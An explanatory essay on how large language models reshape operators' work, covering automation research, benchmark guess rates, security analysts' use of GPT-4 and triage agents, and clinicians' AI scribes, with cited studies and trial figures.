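# How Large Language Models Change the Work of Human Operators and Their Machines

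## Operators and automation before language models, and what a language model adds

An operator is a person who runs or supervises an automated system and answers for what it does. Examples include pilots, analysts who watch a company's network for intruders, physicians who work with computer warnings about drug doses, and sailors who monitor a submarine's sensors. For decades, operators have worked with these systems through displays, alarms, menus and fixed commands. The same workplaces are now starting to use large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Without some older ideas, most of which come from cockpits and chemical plants, it is hard to judge whether these models change what operators do or only help them do it faster.

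*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) uses the example of a technician in charge of an industrial oven. Working by hand, the technician reads the thermometer and turns dials or opens vents to bring the oven to a target temperature. An automatic controller can do the same job by sensing the temperature, comparing it with a setpoint, and driving the heaters and fans. The technician then picks the setpoint, watches the gauges, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. If the controller only displays a suggestion ("reduce fuel flow") and the technician still turns the dial, it is decision support, meaning a system that supplies information, options, or recommendations while a person makes the decision.

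Either way the controller is a tool. Human-machine teaming requires more: work must be arranged so that people and automated systems depend on and adjust to each other on a shared task. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, identify two features that separate a team from tool use: the members' results depend on one another's actions, and the team exists for more than a single interaction. An oven controller that took over the fuel supply when it detected that the technician was busy elsewhere, then handed it back with a report, would come closer to teaming than one that holds a setpoint.

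Researchers have used the term very loosely. When Hughes and Habli reviewed the literature, they had to drop 111 of 252 papers because these used "human-AI teaming" only for the performance of some system with people and AI in it, and gave no account of the set-up. The 53 experimental papers that survived all their filters fell into five types of team, from an AI assistant to groups whose members work as a unit. Under the one label sat a face-recognition system that helps a guard decide whom to let into a building, and an AI that flies reconnaissance missions with two humans. A finding about the guard may not carry over to the aircrew. (Whether it helps anyone to call the machine a "teammate" is a separate dispute.)

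### Workload, awareness and trust

Workload is the mental demand that a task puts on an operator. The usual instrument is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After the task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, searching and deciding the task took
- physical demand
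- temporal demand: how rushed the pace felt
- performance: how well the operator thinks it went, with a high score meaning badly
- effort
- frustration

In the full version, the operator also goes through the fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it. To get the overall score, each rating is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of the results is divided by fifteen. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

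The questionnaire records how hard the work felt. A low score can mean that the machine helps or that the operator has stopped following what it does, so researchers also measure situation awareness. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The technician sees that the oven is at 240 degrees, understands that this is too hot for the current batch, and foresees that the batch will spoil in ten minutes. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Endsley tests situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was going on.

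Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should consider four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. An alarm system, for example, may be highly automated in acquiring information and not automated at all in acting on it. For decisions, they used a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it presents a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. Halfway up the scale, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the human.

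Some researchers think such scales mislead because they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts that divide a fixed list of jobs. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, reports this criticism and a reply from Endsley and others. They argue that the scales give a systematic way to predict how automation affects awareness and workload, and do not require the division of jobs to stay fixed. The reply seems sound, within limits. To compare an operator's job before and after a new system arrives, we need some way to record who does what, and the four functions are adequate for that.

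In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See used "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Too little leads to under-reliance, or rejecting the output when it is right. Lee and See added that trust should also vary with how reliable the system is in each situation, which matters a good deal for language models. Suppose a warning system is right 95% of the time about pumps and 65% of the time about valves. An operator who gives every warning 80% credence is right on average, but trusts the pump warnings too little and the valve warnings too much.

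The best-known problem with relying on automation is automation bias, in which people follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, where the operator does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it, and errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, though they said in interviews that they would not do so on such an alert alone.

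### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on process plants, makes the classic argument that these troubles grow as machines improve. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, plus the new task of watching the machine. The hard work also gets harder, because operators no longer get practice from doing the easy work.

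Bainbridge described how experienced plant operators could move a process to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. Such skills fade without use, as does knowledge, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet that person usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong and the standard responses do not fit. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

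The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in within a minute doesn't have time to form that picture.

Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer decides faster and takes more into account, which is why the owner installed it. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was not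 good enough to make the decision, it is not clear how useful that check is. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Operators did not always accept it. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

Bainbridge's paper drew on other people's studies and reported no new experiment, but later experiments have supported its main argument. The National Academies committee describes what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation gives better results when it works and worse results when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Endsley adds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice when they need to take over. This is partly because people buy automation to free operators for other tasks, and those tasks then take up the operators' attention. Keeping the human involved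 at intermediate levels of automation improves awareness somewhat, but the committee found that this is generally not enough.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design. Bainbridge had already described one such irony, in which organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Few buyers of automation plan for Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful systems, those that hardly ever need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

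### What a language model adds

A conventional automated system responds to a fixed set of inputs. With a language model, the operator can ask any question or give any order in ordinary words, including ones the designer never foresaw. A technician can ask why last night's batches ran hot, or say "keep the second oven cooler until the new shift arrives". Human-factors researchers were already moving in this direction before language models. In "playbook" systems, an operator picks from a menu of preset behaviours instead of programming each step, and the National Academies committee reports that this lowers workload. It also warns that operators who specify less may be less likely to notice when they need to intervene.

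The model can also process text with no fixed structure, such as shift notes, emails, maintenance records, intelligence reports and medical histories. People used to have to read these because no other system could do much with them. A language model can condense a thousand pages of them into one. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, it automates information analysis where earlier automation only collected the information.

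A language model can then draft the options, writing a treatment plan or a patrol schedule from scratch, with arguments for it, whereas a conventional system may rank alternatives that a designer listed in advance. It can also give reasons when the operator asks for them. Bainbridge complained that an operator who disagreed with a computer could not trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement began. A language model's explanations only partly answer that complaint, because they are also generated text, with no guarantee that they describe how the recommendation came about.

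Finally, developers can connect a model to other software so that it can search databases, send messages, run commands or steer a vehicle. Such a system, called an agent, picks its own intermediate steps and changes them as it works, so an operator who approves a goal has not approved each step. Lou and colleagues stress that no one can fully specify these steps in advance.

All this means the operator more often takes advice. Bainbridge argued that a person who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice in thinking. She cited a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The same could easily happen with a model whose every paragraph needs checking.

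Schrills and Franke argue that AI extends the older research on automation rather than overturning it. If an engineer puts a neural network in charge of a heating system, users may lose track of when and why the heater comes on, which is a more intense form of a familiar problem. Lou and colleagues see a break, because earlier systems had bounded outputs and failure modes that people could describe in advance, and agents built on language models have neither. Schrills and Franke have the better case on attention, practice and the decay of skill. Human vigilance has not changed since 1983, and a language model does not lengthen the half-hour for which people can sustain it.

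Lou and colleagues have the stronger argument about errors. Bainbridge said that automatic systems should fail obviously. A broken temperature sensor often does, because its reading drops to zero or jumps about, or two gauges disagree. A language model's wrong answers have the same grammar, tone and layout as its right ones, so, as Lou and colleagues put it, coherence can mask weak grounding in evidence. A colleague who writes a precise and orderly paragraph about a pump has usually looked at the pump, so people learn to trust clear writing, but that habit misleads them when a language model wrote the text. Omissions are even harder to detect. If a summary leaves out the one sentence that mattered, nothing on the page shows the gap, and the operator would have to read the originals to find it, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

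Trust is also harder to calibrate because the system may change over time. Lou and colleagues note that a vendor may update the model, change its hidden instructions or give it new tools, sometimes without the user's knowledge, so the "same" system may behave differently from one month to the next. An operator who spent half a year learning a system's weaknesses may know those of a version that no longer runs.

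### How often models guess

An operator could live with fluent errors if the model declined to answer whenever it lacked the answer. Models differ enormously in this. The best current figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They put together 6,000 difficult questions with short factual answers, in 42 topics that range over health, law, business, engineering and other fields. The model gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, and they state that declining is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

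wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

The figure excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining cases in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it did not know, so "guess rate" is a better name for it.

On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. All four are leading models from autumn 2026.

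If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a guess rate of 59% will answer about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly, while the one with a rate of 4% will answer one or two wrongly. An operator using the second model can treat a refusal as a sign to look the matter up. The first model refuses few questions, so the operator has to check every answer.

The guess rate alone is a poor guide to which model to buy, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. On the Artificial Analysis board, the very small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for overall reliability, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Because there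 are few such questions, only about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a wrong answer. It may be fine for a first draft of a maintenance plan, but not for a drug dose unless someone checks it.

The figures also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on an older version of the question set had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not comparable with the later 59%. Companies' own figures can be quite different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model must measure different things, so a hospital or navy that reads "hallucination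 rate" in a sales document needs to know which questions the company used and what it divided by.

These percentages can't be used to predict how often a particular operator will receive a wrong answer, because workplace systems usually give the model documents to draw on, which the test does not, and often require judgements that have no short factual answer. Jackson and colleagues also found that performance varied by field, with models from three different laboratories leading in different domains. The figures do show that "a language model" is too broad a category for trust calibration. Two operators with identical screens may need quite different habits of checking if their systems use different models.

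### Three signs of a step-change

A step-change alters what the operator's job consists of, rather than just making the same job faster. Vendors readily announce such changes, so it helps to have signs that an outsider could check.

One way a language model can change the work is by changing who does which tasks. Suppose the technician used to write the heating schedule and now reviews one that a model has written. Writing and reviewing require different skills and go wrong in different ways. If the technician still writes the schedule and the model only tidies the wording, only the time spent has changed. To check whether the division of tasks has changed, one can list the tasks before and after, under the four functions of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and note who does each. The division on paper may not be the real one, since a person who formally decides but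 approves every draft within seconds has, in practice, handed the decision to the model.

Another sign is that information reaches the operator by a new path. The technician who once read the shift log, or phoned the colleague who wrote it, now asks the model and sees what it selects. This can help a great deal where nobody had time to read the log. But if the model misreads the log, the mistake carries into everything that relies on its answer, and the colleague may no longer get the phone call in which the odd noise from the burner would have come up. A chat window that displays the same gauge readings as the old panel does not count as a new path.

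The remaining sign of a step-change is scale, meaning that one operator handles far more cases than before. This sign is the easiest to count and also the easiest to misread. An analyst with 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift has twelve minutes for each. With 400 alerts, the same analyst has 72 seconds, and must be doing a different job, perhaps sampling alerts or looking only at those the model flags. A gain of a tenth or a fifth is compatible with the old job, so it is no evidence of a step-change. A count of cases handled also means little without a count of those handled wrongly, because an operator can raise throughput by approving everything.

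## Security analysts who put questions to a language model

A security operations centre is a team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Sensors on laptops, servers and network links send records of activity to a central log system, which raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. An analyst must then work out whether an intruder or ordinary business caused the alert. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of centres run around the clock and that they most often have a full staff of two to ten people.

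The front-line analyst, known as tier 1, either closes an alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues, who investigate in depth and try to contain any intruder. This first sorting is called triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

Most of an analyst's work is looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst at one university handled an alert that a machine in the building had contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst checked the address against outside lists of known threats, searched the logs for the internal address that had contacted it, used a third tool to identify the device at that internal address, and used a fourth to find the device's owner. These systems were not connected,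 so the analyst spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. Deciding whether the alert mattered took a small fraction of the time. Sometimes the analyst must also ask the owner what happened and wait for a reply. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) reports that such waits delayed cases at a multinational company, where an outside vendor handled routine investigations and passed the harder ones to the company's own team.

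Estimates of how many alerts arrive vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) cites a Ponemon Institute survey that found an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. If all seven worked an eight-hour day and did nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each investigated alert. Yet Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* gives an average of 75 minutes for a thorough investigation, so "investigate" cannot mean the same thing in both surveys. Prophet Security also found a median of roughly 100 alerts a day against a mean near 1,000, because a few very large organisations raise the mean. Both surveys come from companies that sell AI to security centres and therefore have a reason to make the load look heavy.

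Nearly all the alerts that security analysts review are harmless. Engineers write broad detection rules to avoid missing attacks, so the rules also fire on legitimate activity that resembles one. This leads to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms because most have proved false or useless. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) links alert fatigue to burnout and overlooked intrusions, but also cites an earlier study whose participants complained less about false alarms than about managers' attachment to metrics.

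### Ten months of questions at eSentire

The most detailed record of what analysts ask a language model comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses the queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024. The analysts worked in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data. Twenty-four of them did front-line triage, and all 45 had volunteered after an announcement on the company's internal chat.

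The analysts used GPT-4 in a browser window, separate from their other tools. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, so its only information about a case was what an analyst pasted in, and company policy forbade pasting confidential data.

The logs held 3,122 queries, and the researchers dropped 32 that the model could not meaningfully answer. Three researchers labelled the remaining 3,090 by phrasing ("what does [x] do"), subject (a command, a file, a piece of malware) and the task behind the query. After a trial run on 20 queries, they independently labelled the same 310 and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 for phrasing, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. They then divided up the rest, about 900 each, and checked one another's labels. They did not label the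 model's answers, so the study does not show whether analysts got what they wanted.

In the largest group of queries, 31%, analysts pasted in a command and asked the model to explain it. Commands are lines of text that tell a computer what to do, and they appear constantly in security logs. In another 22%, analysts asked the model to write or polish text such as incident descriptions, often with no instruction beyond "make this better". Code, scripts and search patterns made up 11%. The rest covered malware, network traffic, email rules and, in some of the longer exchanges, what seem to have been the analysts' own CVs and performance reviews.

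The researchers also grouped successive queries on the same topic into conversations, using a gap of 30 minutes as a rough guide. They found 532 conversations of two or more queries, of which 57% had exactly two and 18% had three. The median two-query conversation took two minutes. But 41% of all queries belonged to no conversation. If each of those counts as an exchange, about 70% of the analysts' exchanges with GPT-4 consisted of a single question.

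Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, and one heavy user sent about 600 of the queries. Excluding the heaviest users did not change the two most common tasks. At the peak in February 2024, 25 analysts were active and each asked little more than one question a day on average, far too few to have changed what their job consisted of.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious". Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did so, all from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence that helps them decide for themselves. That may be so, but GPT-4 had no information about whose machine had run a command or what was normal there, so a sensible analyst would not have asked it for a verdict. Analysts could also get a judgement without asking for one. GPT-4's explanations of commands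 often included the likely intent of whoever wrote the command and anything suspicious about it, which an analyst in a hurry could easily take as a verdict.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and people who volunteer for a trial are more likely than their colleagues to enjoy the tool. Singh and colleagues also had no figures on speed or accuracy. Later sources suggest that analysts have remained cautious with newer models. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 Reddit posts on security work from December 2022 to September 2025. The posters mostly described models as an aid to their own decisions, and only five posts described handing whole classes of routine tasks to a model. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined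 workflow.

### From a command line to a decision

An invented example shows what an explanation does for an analyst. An alert reports that someone has created a scheduled job on an accountant's laptop, and the log contains this command:

```
schtasks /create /tn "NightSync" /tr "powershell -File C:\ProgramData\sync.ps1" /sc daily /st 02:00 /ru SYSTEM
```

The analyst pastes the command into the model and asks what it does. A good answer explains that the command creates a Windows task called NightSync, which will run a script named sync.ps1 at 2 a.m. every day under SYSTEM, an account with almost unlimited rights on the machine. The answer might add that administrators schedule backups this way, and that intruders use the same method to keep their access after the laptop restarts.

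This is useful, especially to someone in their first year who has never met the command. It does not settle whether to close the alert. The analyst must still check:

- whether the model has read the command correctly, by comparing the answer with Microsoft's documentation
- what sync.ps1 contains, since the command gives only its name
- which person or program issued the command, and how the script got onto the laptop
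- whether the IT department scheduled the job, and whether other laptops have it too
- where the script sends data, if it sends any

If the IT department has a record of the change, 300 other laptops have the same task, and the script copies files to the company's backup server, the analyst closes the alert. If there is no such record and the script arrived ten minutes earlier in an email attachment, the analyst escalates at once. The command and the explanation are identical in both cases. Only the company's own records distinguish them, and GPT-4 at eSentire could not access those records.

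Thurner and colleagues interviewed a manager at a centre where a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look just like data theft.

### Does the help improve decisions?

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test. It had 58 participants, none of them professional analysts. Thirty-four sorted emails into phishing and legitimate, and 24 with a background in computer science judged samples of network traffic (a few people did both tasks). Each participant did half the items alone and half with help from a model, which was Llama2-7B, a small model, for the emails and GPT-4 for the network traffic. In the results below, recall is the share of real attacks that people flagged, and precision is the share of their flags that were real attacks.

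| Task | Recall alone | Recall with model | Precision alone | Precision with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 91% | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| Network intrusions | 59% | 75% | 73% | 78% |

People improved at both tasks and missed far fewer intrusions. But each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples in each condition. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so some of the gain may come from practice.

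In the intrusion task, participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one in 14 cases, but in five they gave up a right answer because the model was wrong. In another six, they ignored correct advice and stayed wrong. In the email task, participants were more likely to follow advice that the model stated definitely, such as "This is a phishing email", and this effect was as strong for wrong advice as for right advice.

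Professionals in a live security centre seem to be warier. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral students in the multinational's security team for six months. The students did analysts' work and built tools with them, including one that wrote log searches and one that drafted accounts of how incidents happened. Analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They asked whether they could inspect it quickly, whether the tool would produce the same result again, and whether checking it would take as much time as it saved.

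The early versions often failed that last test. The search tool filled in generic or invented values because it could not read the alert, and most of its examples came from the vendor's website. It improved when analysts could paste in the log and add searches they had written themselves. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. That is thin evidence of adoption, and Hahn and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of performance. Their account does suggest that the model's lack of local knowledge was a larger obstacle than gaps in its understanding of security, as in the laptop example.

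### Why the worry moved to missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers and heads of security, and all had used language models. When asked to rate five risks, almost all put over-reliance at the top. One head of security said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

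Language models change how security alerts are dismissed, and therefore which mistakes analysts see. Older tools raise alarms and leave the analyst to dismiss them, so the analyst sees each false alarm and loses a few minutes and a little patience to it. When a model dismisses alerts, or an analyst dismisses them based on its answers, the analyst doesn't see the model's mistakes. These mistakes are also more serious than false alarms, because a missed intruder may go on to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. Since nobody reopens a closed alert, the analyst never learns that the model was wrong and cannot judge how much to trust it.

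Interviewees expected people to check the model's output less over time. One manager described people skipping the review once because the tool has been working well, then skipping it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Interviewees blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. A few admitted that they did not always check. Much of this was expectation rather than experience, and the researchers had themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent in the answers.

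Some experimental evidence now supports the fear. Tsegai and colleagues gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them caused by the attacker, and let the agents search the logs before closing or escalating each one. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

The main problem was how the agents handled empty search results. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, though an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking the agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

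Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another argues against it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to a human. The improvement is impressive, but the test was easy. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A single line of code that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, or 2.2%, and raised no false alarms. The 3.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well the system would work where attacks and ordinary activity trigger the same rules. The failure of the five common designs is more informative, because simple sorting could have handled these alerts.

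Most of the interviewees wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is the right preference, because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, but it again leaves analysts with the many false alarms that wore them out.

### Evidence or a verdict

Singh and colleagues use the 4% figure to argue that a tool used for investigations should show log excerpts, traces of commands and links to known attack techniques, but leave off the label "malicious" or "harmless". They did not test this design rule, and propose comparing the two styles in future research.

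Analysts who see no verdict have to reach one themselves, which keeps them in practice. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies to reading logs as much as to running a chemical plant. The analysts also have a chance to notice that the evidence doesn't fit. Leaving out the verdict also removes the confident sentence that swayed people in the phishing experiment.

But a model that selects the evidence can mislead an analyst without giving a verdict. The result "No records found" is itself evidence, and it misled the agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues. If the model leaves out the one log entry that matters, a page of accurate excerpts will falsely reassure the analyst. Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed doubted that seeing a model's reasons and sources would protect them from error, because a model can give sound arguments for a wrong conclusion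 and its citations are not always reliable. The rule works best when the analyst can open the original record beside the excerpt and run further searches.

Checking a model's answers takes time, and how much depends on the design. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university centre, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an agent that performs the chain of lookups and drafts the closing report. The agent can read the centre's systems but cannot change anything in them. It lays out its findings as an analyst would, and a later version added a screenshot of each lookup so that analysts could check it without repeating the search. When other analysts used the agent during the last four months, they reused its output in their reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per case.

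This changes the division of tasks more than anything at eSentire did. The machine now gathers the information and writes it up, while the analyst reviews and decides. The figures need some care because the researchers compared logged times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took, and the analysts who used the agent most had chosen to. A reuse rate above 90% could mean that analysts checked the drafts and found them good, or that they stopped checking.

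Even taken at face value, the time saving does not solve the problem of volume. Halving the time per case would at most double the number of cases a team can examine, taking the average team in the Ponemon survey from 37% of its alerts to 74%. More than 1,100 alerts a day would still go unexamined, and one person can review only so much AI output, however well a designer arranges it. Larger savings come from letting the model decide more. Two analysts in the posts that Nath and colleagues collected described doing this, though neither reported how many attacks were missed. One said triage time had dropped from about 45 minutes to under two, with a model preparing the analysis and a person approving any action. The other described a team whose model assesses noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the unusual ones to a human.

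The advice to show evidence suits alerts where a wrong closure would do serious damage and the analyst has several minutes to spend. Without a machine's verdict, the rest would often go unread, and a verdict may well be better than that. A centre that relies on such verdicts needs to know how often they are wrong, and rereading a sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find out. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack and the model closes 40% of those, an analyst who rereads 50 closed alerts a day will find a missed attack about once in 50 days. Many organisations already employ specialists to stage attacks on their systems, and counting how many of these the model dismisses would give an answer much sooner.

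## Clinicians whose notes are written by a language model

Hospitals use software called an ambient scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and uses a language model to draft the note for the patient's record. The clinician was in the room and can check the note against memory, whereas a security analyst who reads a model's summary of an incident rarely saw it happen.

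Clinicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Human scribes can do the typing, but they are expensive and scarce. Software that writes notes with a language model has spread fast. *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a survey in which 40% of 598 British general practitioners were using it, and reports that roughly 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use it.

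### From recording to signature

Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, describe how clinicians at UCSF use a scribe. The clinician asks everyone in the room for consent, starts the recording on a phone and talks with the patient. The software cannot see the physical examination, so the clinician has to say the findings aloud. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs. At one hospital, the median wait for a draft fell from 76 seconds in July 2023 to 38 by April 2024, according to *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence*.

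*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how the draft fills four sections of the record in Stanford's emergency department: the history of the illness, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The assessment and plan can contain a diagnosis, so a clinician can't check that section just by remembering what people said. The note also includes a statement that the clinician has reviewed it.

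Clinicians are spared most of the typing and no longer have to remember a conversation until they have time to write it up, but they must ask for consent, describe the examination aloud and read a note they didn't write. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary-care visits, the share of the encounter spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2%. However, reviewing and editing took extra time, and the encounters were not significantly shorter.

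Clinicians can check drafts for some predictable faults. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists words credited to the wrong speaker, unsupported statements, misplaced emphasis, and statements that remain in the draft after being corrected in the conversation. If a patient says "10 milligrams" and a minute later "no, 20", the draft may still contain the 10.

### The randomised trials

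The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials. The first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of three equal groups for two months. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a competing product, Nabla, and the control group wrote notes as usual.

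*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the second trial, which took place at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, eventually received a product called Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the control group. The table gives differences from the control condition, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

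| | DAX Copilot (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% | 71% (median) |
| Time on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.34 hours per eight-hour day (−0.43 to −0.25) |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |
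| Task load, 0–400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | improved |

The task-load score comes from a four-question scale related to the NASA-TLX. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes the Wisconsin burnout result and rates the evidence on time savings across studies as low-certainty. Consultant360 reports that professional fulfilment, the other main outcome in Wisconsin, did not rise significantly. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* mentions another randomised trial that also found less burnout and less time spent on notes. Clinicians in that trial switched between two scribes.

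The time savings are small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4:30 to 3:49 (minutes and seconds) with Nabla, an AI scribe. It also fell from 4:22 to 4:04 in the control group, which had no scribe, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes over 20 notes. However, physicians used Nabla in fewer than a third of visits and may have saved considerably more time per note in those.

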